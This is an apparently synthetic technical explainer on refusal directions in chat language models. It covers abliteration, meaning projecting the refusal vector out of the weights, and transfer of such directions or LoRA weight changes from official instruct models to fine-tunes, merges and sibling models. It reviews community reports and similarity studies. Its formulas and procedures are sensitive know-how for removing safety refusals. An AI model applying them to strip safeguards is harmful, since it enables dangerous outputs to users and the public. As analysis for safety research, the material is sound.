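# Applying an official instruct model's refusal direction to community fine-tunes of the same family

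## What a refusal direction is, and how models in a family are related

A refusal direction is a vector inside a chat-trained language model that points from the model's average internal state on harmless requests to its average on harmful ones. In many chat models, removing the component of the internal state along this vector stops most refusals, and adding the vector makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A developer can compute the vector in one model and use it on another of the same internal width. The direction is called native when used on the model it came from and transferred when used on any other. Models trained separately from scratch don't share internal coordinates, so the practical interest is in transfer between an official chat model and the community variants that share weights with it.

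Such variants exist because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download and adapt these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Developers usually train such a model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Further training on conversations and preference judgements produces an instruct model, the chat version, which follows instructions but refuses harmful ones.

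Outsiders then build on either version. Fine-tuning means training further from existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, built from pairs of thin matrices. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a survey of the model repository Hugging Face, found that most generative models there rely on such adapters. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student picks up behaviour from the teacher, but its weights derive from its own starting model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that every mainstream merging method is linear or nearly so, which means each matrix in a merge is close to a weighted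 sum of the corresponding matrices in its parents.

### From activations to a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of several thousand numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed this running vector under the name residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a stored vector for the token. Every layer then makes two additions to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately:

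after attention: h̃ = h + Attention(h)

after the MLP: h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so all later layers can read what it writes along a given direction unless something cancels it. The residual stream is therefore a natural place to look for a signal that makes the rest of the model refuse.

To find one, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at a given layer and token position. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

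r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction. The candidates were tested on separate validation requests to find one that lowered refusal when removed, raised it when added, and otherwise had little effect on the model. Two researchers who start from the same model can therefore get somewhat different refusal directions if they pick different layers or requests, which complicates comparisons across models.

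Removing the direction from an activation is called ablation. First scale r to length 1. The dot product r·h then measures how much of h lies along r, and subtracting that amount leaves nothing along r:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 5) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones produce (2, 1) and (0, 1). The harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

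| Request | Activation h | Component along r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmful 2 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmless 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |

After ablation, harmful request 1 and harmless request 1 have the same activation, as do the two requests in the second pair. A later layer that used the component along r to trigger refusal can therefore no longer distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Conversely, adding the full difference (3, 4) to harmless request 1 gives (5, 5), the activation of harmful request 1. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and do not pair off so neatly. Ablation leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged, including most of what the request was about.

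The table also shows a weakness of the formula. Ablation sets the component to zero, but the harmless requests have components of 0.8 and 2.0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that the ablated vector is not guaranteed to be meaningful to the model. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which has a different architecture, ablation produced nonsense text. A failed transfer can also produce nonsense, so a drop in refusals is weak evidence of success until someone has checked that the answers still make sense.

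### The same projection in the weights

Ablation as described so far happens while the model runs. A developer can get the same effect permanently by changing the matrices that write to the residual stream. If a matrix W produces a block's output, its replacement is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

which applies the projection to everything W can produce. A block that would have added (5, 5) to the stream in the example now adds (0.8, −0.6). Arditi and colleagues proved that if every matrix writing to the stream gets this treatment, the token embeddings included, the result is identical to ablating the direction at every layer and position. The open-weight community calls the permanent edit abliteration. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives the general version with an adjustable strength, so that an edit can remove part of the component or all of it.

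The proof assumes that the model adds each block's output to the residual stream unchanged, which isn't true of every architecture. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 models rescale each block's output before adding it, so part of the direction that the edit was meant to remove still reaches the stream. In those families, a weak result from a weight edit may be due to the architecture and therefore be poor evidence about the direction itself.

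### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues posted a preview on 27 April 2024, and the full paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted one direction and tested the effects of removing it and adding it.

The team first tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and with the direction ablated they mostly stopped refusing. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95 percent to 1 percent. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology and inability, and used a separate classifier model to judge whether the answers were harmful. The second measure matters because an answer can avoid the stock phrases without giving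 the user anything useful.

Then they added the direction at the single layer it came from while the models answered harmless requests, and the models began refusing these as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give the health benefits of yoga. This result rules out the explanation that ablation stops refusals merely by damaging the model, because damage would not make a model refuse a question about yoga. More recently, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also reports in its control experiments that removing the direction lowered refusal and steering along it raised refusal. Removal left the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction affects willingness to answer more than knowledge.

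Ablating the refusal direction had little effect on most capability tests. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights and compared the edited models with the originals on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Scores stayed within the margin of error except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, by 1.0 point for Llama 2 70B and 3.5 for Yi 34B. Its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse, so some of the drop may come from the change in refusal and not from lost knowledge.

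Removing the refusal direction did not always eliminate refusal. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of the requests in another benchmark, HarmBench, when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but to only 22.6 percent under Meta's default one. That default prompt asks for safe answers, and the edited model could plausibly still follow it. Refusal in at least one family could thus still be triggered in another way after the direction was removed. The edited Qwen models showed no comparable gap. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect. Arditi and colleagues did not claim to know what the vector represents, which might be something like "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found several distinct directions that share a large common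 component.

Newer models have also proved less uniform than the original 13. Young applied a tuned variant of the single-direction edit to an older and a newer release in five pairs of models, and had an automatic judge count refusals on 972 harmful prompts that had played no part in the tuning. The newer release kept more refusal in four of the five pairs. The OLMo pair is the clearest case, because the unedited models refused almost equally often:

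| Pair (older → newer) | Refusal before the edit, older → newer | Refusal after the edit, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 47.4% → 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 73.8% → 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 33.5% → 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 32.8% → 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 20.6% → 54.6% |

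These figures are noisy. Young ran each edit on the four larger pairs only once, and repeat runs on the small pair suggest that the Gemma and Mistral differences are within ordinary variation between runs. The edit on Gemma-4-31B failed. The procedure also differs from the 2024 one, so the table does not replicate it. But the table does show that a model's native direction can work poorly, so judging a transferred direction requires comparing it with the native one. If a model's own direction removes only a fifth of its refusals, a relative's direction that removes a sixth has transferred rather well. There is also measurement error. Young found that phrase-matching and the automatic judge agreed on average across edited models but differed by 7 percentage points on a typical one.

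### Parents, children and siblings

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the terms of a family tree. One example tree starts from a Granite 3.1 model by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the IBM model's eighteen children, five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantisations, which are copies that store the same weights at lower precision. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own.

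For refusal directions, a much smaller tree contains the distinction that matters:

```
Base model
│
├── Instruct model (official release)
│     ├── Fine-tune A     child of the instruct model
│     └── Fine-tune B     child of the instruct model
│
└── Fine-tune C           child of the base model,
                          sibling of the instruct model

Merge of A and C          two parents, one from each branch
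```

Fine-tunes A and C may look alike to a user, since both might be role-play models of the same size with the same family name in their titles. But A started from weights that had already been through the official safety training. It therefore began with the instruct model's refusal direction, and the open question is how far A's own training moved it. C never had the official safety training. If C refuses harmful requests at all, it learned to do so from its own data, and the instruct model's direction can work on it only if the two models arrived at similar directions separately. This is more plausible given that Arditi and colleagues found that base models already carry the direction. Still, a successful transfer to A shows mainly that the direction survived further training, whereas a successful transfer to C shows that two separate training processes converged on similar directions.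 The merge is harder to place because its weights are roughly a blend of one model that inherited the official direction and one that did not.

Models derived from instruct models are probably common. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced the lineage of 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found that the instruct model had the most connections, more than the base model from which the whole family descends. It is hard to say how common such models are in general, because fewer than 30 percent of the models on Hugging Face named a parent when *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* surveyed it, and nobody verifies the parents that uploaders do name.

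Hugging Face's "base_model" field adds to the confusion because it can name any model the uploader built on. Under the site's guide to documenting a model, *Model Cards*, uploaders enter the parent in this field, and the guide's own example is Zephyr 7B, a chat model. The guide also distinguishes fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies, but a reader still has to look up the named parent to tell whether a model is a child or a sibling of an instruct model. If the field is empty, comparing weights can sometimes identify the parent. Bin Adil and Aamir compared small samples of weights and picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in their test that had a parent among them.

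## What open-weight developers reused, and what they reported

A developer who has abliterated an official instruct model can use the result on a fine-tune of that model in two ways, and people call both of them reuse. The developer can project the official model's refusal direction out of the fine-tune's weights, or add to the fine-tune the weight change that abliteration made in the official model. The two methods have nearly the same effect when the fine-tune differs little from the official model, but their effects can differ after a lot of further training. All the developers' reports found so far describe adding a weight change, so they are only indirect evidence about reusing the direction.

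### Reusing a direction and reusing a weight change

Let W be one of the parent's matrices that write to the residual stream, D what fine-tuning added to it, and p the parent's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The child's matrix is then W + D, and abliterating the parent changes W by −ppᵀW. Multiplying an edited matrix by pᵀ gives whatever it can still write along p:

reusing the direction: pᵀ[(W + D) − ppᵀ(W + D)] = 0

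reusing the weight change: pᵀ[(W + D) − ppᵀW] = pᵀD

Both lines follow from pᵀp = 1. Projecting p out of the child leaves no component along p. Adding the parent's change to the child subtracts only the parent matrix's component along p, so the contribution from fine-tuning remains.

The earlier worked example had a block that added (5, 5) to the stream, a component of 7 along the refusal direction. The table applies both edits to three imaginary children of that model, with every number measured along p:

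| Effect of fine-tuning | Child before the edit | After projecting p out | After adding the parent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes away 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

A child trained to refuse in new ways might resemble the top row, with the new refusals strengthening the signal along p. Projecting p out would then remove both the new and the inherited refusals, while the parent's weight change would remove only the inherited ones. If the child learned its new refusals along another direction, neither edit would remove them. The parent's weight change could therefore fail on such a child for at least two reasons, and projecting p out of the child's own weights would help tell them apart.

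The bottom row shows a child whose fine-tuning had already removed most of the signal. The parent's change subtracts more than remains and pushes the component to −5. Even the harmless requests in the earlier example had positive components, so a component this low may never have occurred during the child's training, and the child's answers could get worse.

Weight changes are also easy to share. Every column of −ppᵀW is a multiple of p, so the matrix has rank one and a low-rank adapter can store it compactly. Anyone can then add the adapter to a model whose matrices have the same shape. This is arithmetically possible even if the two models are unrelated.

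### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Two of the reports use a single adapter from Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Llama-3-Instruct-abliteration-LoRA-8B*, by the Hugging Face user grimjim, describes extracting the adapter by comparing the official model with a version that another developer had abliterated. grimjim then added the adapter to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta's next release. In *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated_via_adapter*, grimjim wrote that the result "appears to work" and inferred that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have many features in common, but gave no refusal rates.

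Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each have their own base and instruct models, so this is a transfer between versions, not from a parent to a known child. If V is the Llama 3.1 matrix and W is the Llama 3 matrix, the component along p after the edit is pᵀ(V − W). The edit can work well only if pᵀV and pᵀW are nearly equal, which states grimjim's inference more exactly.

There is independent evidence that the two versions are close, and it has nothing to do with refusal. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the Llama 3 8B base model from its instruct version and added the whole difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. With no further training, the base model became a capable chat model:

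| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.4 | 56.6 | 21.9 |
| Base model plus the Llama 3 change | 83.3 | 79.8 | 32.6 |
| Official instruct model | 80.5 | 86.5 | 31.3 |

If the entire effect of instruction training carries over this well, it isn't surprising that a small edit to refusal does too, so grimjim's result need not reflect anything special about how the two versions represent refusal. But none of the benchmarks in the table measures refusal, so Lin and colleagues' result doesn't confirm that the edit worked.

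Lin and colleagues also tested when such transfers fail. They took five checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and added the resulting weight changes to the other checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 percent on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the change from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1 percent, slightly above the 75.5 percent from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the change from the earliest checkpoint cut the score to 19.6 percent. They conclude that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning roughly that performance doesn't collapse along the straight line between their weights. A weight change can therefore do serious damage even within one training run if the models are far enough apart, and the Llama 3.1 result doesn't show that such edits work across model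 families in general.

A second developer, mlabonne, seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. According to the hosting company Featherless AI's model summary, *mlabonne/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, mlabonne compared Llama 3 models with and without abliteration and merged the difference into Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The summary has no refusal figures either.

### Hermes 3: a sibling of the instruct model

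mlabonne also applied the technique to Hermes 3, a series of chat models that the company Nous Research built on Llama 3.1. The reports cover an 8B and a 70B model. For the larger one, mlabonne, in *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B-lorablated*, offers a single example as evidence of reduced refusal: the original declines a question that mlabonne considers legitimate, and the edited model answers it.

The interpretation of this example depends on whether Hermes 3 was trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 or the Instruct version. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) write in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that they chose Llama 3.1 "for base models", which could mean either, as could Hugging Face's "base_model" field. Nous Research's model card, *Hermes 3*, lists the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B as the starting point for the 70B version. The Hugging Face tags reproduced in Mixpeek's *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B* likewise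 list the pretrained 8B model for the 8B version. Hermes 3 and the official instruct model were therefore trained separately from the same pretrained model, and Hermes 3 never went through Meta's safety training.

For siblings the algebra changes slightly. Let B be the base model's matrix, A what Meta's instruction training added to it, and N what Nous Research's training added. The official model's abliteration subtracts the part of B + A along p. Adding that change to Hermes 3 leaves:

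pᵀ(B + N) − pᵀ(B + A) = pᵀ(N − A)

The edit removes the signal exactly only if both training processes added the same amount along p. There is some reason to doubt this, because Teknium and colleagues filtered refusals out of their training data, and Nous Research's launch announcement, *Freedom at the Frontier*, describes the model as "uncensored". If Nous Research's training added less along p than Meta's as a result, the official model's weight change would overshoot, as in the bottom row of the table of imaginary children.

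Hermes 3 probably had few refusals to remove. mlabonne's example shows that it had some, but if a model refuses only 10 percent of requests, its refusal rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points, and a single exchange is very weak evidence of a change that small. Teknium and colleagues also describe Hermes 3 as highly sensitive to its system prompt, so a different prompt might have changed the answer without any edit to the weights.

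mlabonne did publish capability scores for the edited 70B model, among them 71.4 on IFEval. Teknium and colleagues had reported 81.2 for the unedited one. The edit may have cost the model some ability to follow instructions, but the scores come from separate evaluations that may have differed in their settings. Running both models through the same test would have settled this.

There is a further problem with the 70B report. mlabonne describes the adapter as the difference between Llama 3 70B Instruct and an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. With V for the Llama 3.1 matrix and W for the Llama 3 one, as before, that difference is:

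(V − ppᵀV) − W = (V − W) − ppᵀV

The last term is the refusal edit, and V − W is everything else that changed between the two releases. Extracting a low-rank adapter normally keeps only the largest components of a difference, which here could come mostly from the version change. If the description is accurate, nobody can attribute the edited model's behaviour to the refusal edit alone.

It may be a slip, though. One copy of mlabonne's card for the smaller model, *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B-lorablated*, lists Llama 3.1 models on both sides of the comparison, which would leave the refusal edit as the only difference. Another copy calls the unedited model Llama 3.1 but gives the identifier of a Llama 3 model next to it. The 70B card also repeats a technical detail that fits only the 8B model, so mlabonne probably adapted it from the 8B card. The 8B report is therefore the cleaner of the two, although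 its evidence of reduced refusal is also just one example.

### SuperNova-Lite: a partial failure

The most informative report is grimjim's *Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite-lorabilterated-8B*. grimjim took the same Llama 3 adapter that had appeared to work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and added it to SuperNova-Lite, an 8B model from Arcee AI. grimjim called the edit partially successful. The model complied more often when a request was framed as a hypothetical or as role-play, but its baseline safety "appears intact". grimjim hypothesised that distillation had given the model additional safety behaviour, encoded differently from the behaviour the original edit targeted.

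Arcee AI lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model on which the adapter had seemed to work, as the starting model for *Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite*. The gap between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. Something in Arcee AI's training probably matters, provided grimjim judged the two edited models on similar requests, which the reports don't specify.

However, according to Arcee AI's *Arcee-SuperNova*, the company trained the model in stages, first distilling the much larger Llama 3.1 405B Instruct into the 8B model, then training the result on a set of complex instructions, and finally merging it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The merge is the least likely of these stages to have caused the problem. If it was close to a weighted average, it moved the model back towards its parent and shrank D, which should have made the parent's weight change fit better.

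Distillation is a possible explanation, but the student presumably had few chances to copy the teacher's refusals. Arcee AI distilled the larger 70B SuperNova on coding and mathematics samples, which would presumably include few harmful requests, and says it trained the 8B model on similar principles. The later training set also concentrated on mathematics and code. But larger models, mainly the same 405B model, wrote its answers, so that stage was also a kind of distillation and is hard to separate from the first.

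Even if distillation did strengthen refusal, it may have done so without changing how refusal is encoded. Arcee AI's training may simply have increased what the model writes along the original direction. Adding the Llama 3 weight change would leave that increase in place, so the model would keep refusing. Projecting the parent's direction out of SuperNova-Lite's own weights would test this. If most refusals then stopped, the direction had survived and the weight change was merely the wrong size. If they continued, grimjim's hypothesis would be much more plausible. grimjim doesn't report such a test, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations. The next section covers more direct evidence, from measurements of how similar distilled models' directions are to those of their relatives.

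grimjim also took the partial success as proof that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share an ancestor. They may well do so, given Lin and colleagues' results, but "proof" is too strong. Damaging a model's weights can disrupt refusal along with everything else, and grimjim reports no comparison with a random change of the same size.

### How much weight the reports can bear

The reports cover five edited models from two developers, all in the Llama 3 and 3.1 families. None gives refusal rates before and after the edit on a fixed set of requests. None compares the effect of using the official instruct model's direction with the effect of using the edited model's own, so the transfer ratio, which is the first effect as a share of the second, can't be computed. The controlled transfer tests discussed later include some of these comparisons, but on other models.

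Successes are also likely to be overrepresented. People upload models they think others will want, and a model that still refuses after an edit meant to stop it has little appeal. grimjim published the SuperNova-Lite result, labelled as an experiment in model safety, but other developers may have discarded similar results. The ratio of successes to failures among published models is therefore a poor estimate of how often the technique works. The reports establish only that developers tried it and that at least one of them found that the same weight change gave visibly different results on two closely related models.

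### The scale of the practice

Removing safeguards from open-weight models is common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could…*, published by the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration. Some of these models may not have been abliterated, since "uncensored" also covers models fine-tuned on data without refusals. The figure also doesn't show how many used a transferred direction or weight change.

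Other counts differ considerably because they used different methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for keywords that included "roleplay" as well as more explicit terms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) has the largest count, with 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of those were original uncensored models, while 8,164 were compressed copies of existing ones, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

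The 10a Labs survey comes closest to describing technique, but it doesn't separate native directions from transferred ones. For 21 percent of the originals, the researchers couldn't tell from the metadata how the developer had removed the safeguards. They attributed 54 percent of new originals in the first quarter of 2026 to Heretic, which searches for refusal directions in whatever model the user supplies. Much of the recent growth therefore probably comes from native directions. Automation has also made developers less dependent on borrowing a direction or an adapter to avoid the work of finding a new one.

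The only figure found for reuse specifically is much smaller, at 48 merges that Hugging Face lists as built with grimjim's Llama 3 adapter. This count covers only one adapter and omits any merges whose uploaders didn't name it. It may also include merges with Llama 3 Instruct itself, the model the adapter was made for.

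## How similar refusal directions are across a family

The developers' reports don't show how well an official model's refusal direction fits the models they edited. Researchers can check the fit more directly by extracting a direction from each of two related models and calculating the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the largest set of such measurements, fine-tunes scored between 0.68 and 0.93 against the official instruct model, and merges between 0.67 and 0.79. A direction with a cosine of 0.7 can still miss about half of the refusal signal in the fine-tune or merge.

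### What a cosine predicts

Let p be the parent's refusal direction and q the child's native direction, both scaled to length 1, with cosine c = p·q. Suppose that a harmful request shifts the child's activation by an amount s along q, compared with a harmless request. Ablating p turns this shift from sq into s(q − cp). What remains along the child's own direction is

q·s(q − cp) = s(1 − c²)

so a fraction 1 − c² of the signal survives. In the earlier worked example, p was (0.6, 0.8). Give the child the direction (0, 1), which makes the cosine 0.8, and let a harmful request shift its activation by (0, 5). The component of this shift along p is 4, so ablation subtracts (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (−2.4, 1.8). The signal along the child's direction has fallen from 5 to 1.8, or 36 percent of its original size.

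About 8 percent of the signal remains at a cosine of 0.96, 19 percent at 0.9, 47 percent at 0.73 and 68 percent at 0.57.

The calculation assumes that the child's later layers look for refusal exactly along q. They may not, because q is only a difference between two averages. It contains everything that separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, including differences in topic that have no effect on refusal. If the later layers respond to some other direction u, the surviving fraction is

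1 − c(u·p)/(u·q)

If p and q have equal components along u, the surviving fraction is 1 − c, which is 27 percent at a cosine of 0.73. Nothing survives if u coincides with p, however low the cosine, and everything survives if u is perpendicular to p. In principle, the same cosine can therefore accompany either complete success or complete failure, so 1 − c² is best treated as a rough default.

Refusal also doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to the signal. A model might stop refusing once half of the signal is gone, or keep refusing with only a tenth of it left if fine-tuning had already strengthened the signal. For this reason, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the length and cosine of each direction to describe how it had changed, but ran a separate ablation to test whether refusal depended on it.

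### What counts as high or low

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value (1 divided by the square root of 4,096). Consistent with this, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines all below 0.05 between random vectors and the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model. Even a cosine of 0.3 is therefore far too high to be a coincidence.

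Chance is a weak baseline for comparing refusal directions within a model family. The models share internal coordinates, and they probably represented harmful content in similar ways before refusal training, since Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction active in base models on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Two related models could therefore have fairly similar directions because they classify the same requests as harmful, even if they respond to those requests differently.

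The best upper reference point for similarity within a family is the similarity between directions extracted from a single model with different prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, extracted directions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five separate sets of prompts. Pairs of these directions had an average cosine of 0.939, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.888 to 0.974. Each set had only 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, so some of the variation is sampling noise. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, small random samples gave directions with an average cosine of 0.96 to a reference direction, but the average fell to 0.84 when the reference came from a different dataset. Directions based on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the reference direction for harmful requests.

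A cosine of 0.96 between the refusal directions of a parent and a child model is about as high as we could expect from measuring the same model twice. If the researchers used different prompts for the two models, a cosine of 0.85 could reflect either a real difference between the models or just the change of dataset.

### The fingerprint study

The largest set of measurements comes from *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), which proposes using a model's refusal direction to identify the official model it descends from. Xu and Sheng studied seven official instruct models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and 76 derivatives chosen for having the most likes on Hugging Face. This sample is more relevant to community practice than models trained for an experiment, but it provides little evidence about the many derivatives that few people use.

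For each model they ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and computed the difference between the average activations at each layer. They scaled each layer's direction to length 1 and averaged the directions over the middle 90 percent of layers. Using only 500 prompts gave nearly the same result, with a cosine above 0.98, so sampling noise probably explains little of the variation between models. The cosines with the official model were:

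| Official model | Quantised copy | Adapter | Fine-tune | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.989 | 0.941 | 0.907 | 0.718 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.882 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.981 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.730 | 0.779 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.993 | 0.795 | 0.934 | 0.680 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.991 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 0.785 |

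The average similarity is 0.985 for quantised copies, 0.904 for adapters, 0.845 for fine-tunes and 0.724 for merges. By the 1 − c² rule, ablating the official direction would leave about 3, 18, 29 and 48 percent of the signal. The official direction should therefore work almost perfectly on a quantised copy, whose weights are nearly the same as the official model's. For fine-tunes, the rule predicts that 13 percent of the signal would remain in the Mixtral one and 54 percent in the Llama 3.1 70B one, so "fine-tune of an instruct model" is too broad a category to support one prediction.

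Each cell probably describes a single model, because the table's values nearly match those in a separate comparison of named Llama 3.1 8B derivatives, which gives the cosines of one adapter, one fine-tune and one merge with a quantised copy. If so, nobody can tell whether Llama fine-tunes drift further than Gemma ones or whether Xu and Sheng happened to pick a heavily trained Llama fine-tune. They also don't report whether each fine-tune started from the instruct model or the base model, so some of the fine-tunes may share a base with the instruct model rather than derive from it.

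By contrast, among eight unrelated models of about 7 billion parameters, each from a separate training run, the largest cosine between refusal directions had an absolute value of 0.031. The typical absolute value was about 0.015, almost exactly what random directions would produce. These low values don't show that the models refuse in different ways, because separately trained models don't share coordinates. Their directions would look unrelated even if refusal worked identically in all of them.

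### Problems with the fingerprint study

Several statements in the paper don't match its results. Xu and Sheng write that similarity stays above 0.9 under common changes such as fine-tuning and quantisation, but only three of the seven fine-tunes in their table reach 0.9. They also write that standard derivatives exceed 0.80, but all seven merges, two fine-tunes and one adapter are below 0.80. The table is more reliable, since it gives individual values that roughly agree with their second comparison of the Llama models.

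The identification results are harder to reconcile with the table. Xu and Sheng report that their method matched all 76 derivatives to the correct official family. They define a match's margin as the derivative's similarity to the best-matching family minus its similarity to the runner-up. Merges had an average margin of 0.796, which is higher than every merge similarity in the table. For a margin that large, the runner-up's similarity would have to be clearly negative, but the runner-up is the best of five unrelated families, whose similarities should all be near zero. The mismatch is larger for the compressed fingerprint they used in this test, on which merges scored only 0.50 to 0.61. The 76 derivatives may include merges much closer to their parents than those in the table, but Xu and Sheng don't report individual scores that would confirm this. They also don't explain how they compared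 families whose models have different widths, although a cosine is only defined for vectors of equal length.

The perfect identification rate may well be correct, but identifying a model's family from its refusal direction is poor evidence that refusal in particular has survived fine-tuning. Two earlier methods, HuRef and REEF, also scored 100 percent in Xu and Sheng's comparison, and they use weights or general representations instead of refusal, so ancestry evidently leaves traces throughout a model.

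Xu and Sheng also tested two models whose developers had deliberately weakened refusal, one of them by abliteration, and found cosines of 0.475 and 0.502. They attribute these lower-than-usual values to the removal of safety behaviour. However, both models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the two official Llama models whose derivatives the study measured are from Llama 3.1. The version difference could explain part of the drop, but the study includes no unedited Llama 3 model to show how much.

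For ablation, the averaging over layers matters more than any of these errors. Arditi and colleagues chose one direction from one layer because removing it had the largest useful effect. Xu and Sheng's fingerprint gives equal weight to nearly every layer, including layers whose directions may do nothing when removed. Suppose a parent's directions at two layers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the child's are (1, 0) and (0, −1). The directions at the first layer are identical, so ablation with the parent's direction might work perfectly if that layer is the one that matters. Yet the averages, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), are perpendicular. The averages can also be similar when the directions match poorly at the one layer a developer would use.

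Perfect ablation would leave the abliterated model with no component along the removed direction, so its new native direction should have a cosine of 0 with the removed one. The fingerprint instead gave 0.475, presumably because it includes layers whose directions differ from the one the developer removed.

### Distilled and pruned models

The comparison of Llama 3.1 8B derivatives includes two that changed more drastically. One is DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, and the other is a pruned model, meaning one from which the developer removed a large share of the weights. Xu and Sheng compared both with the quantised copy of the instruct model instead of the instruct model itself:

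| Llama 3.1 8B derivative | Cosine with the official model | Cosine with the quantised copy | Signal left by the 1 − c² rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.961 | 0.950 | 8% |
| Merge | 0.779 | 0.770 | 39% |
| Fine-tune | 0.730 | 0.728 | 47% |
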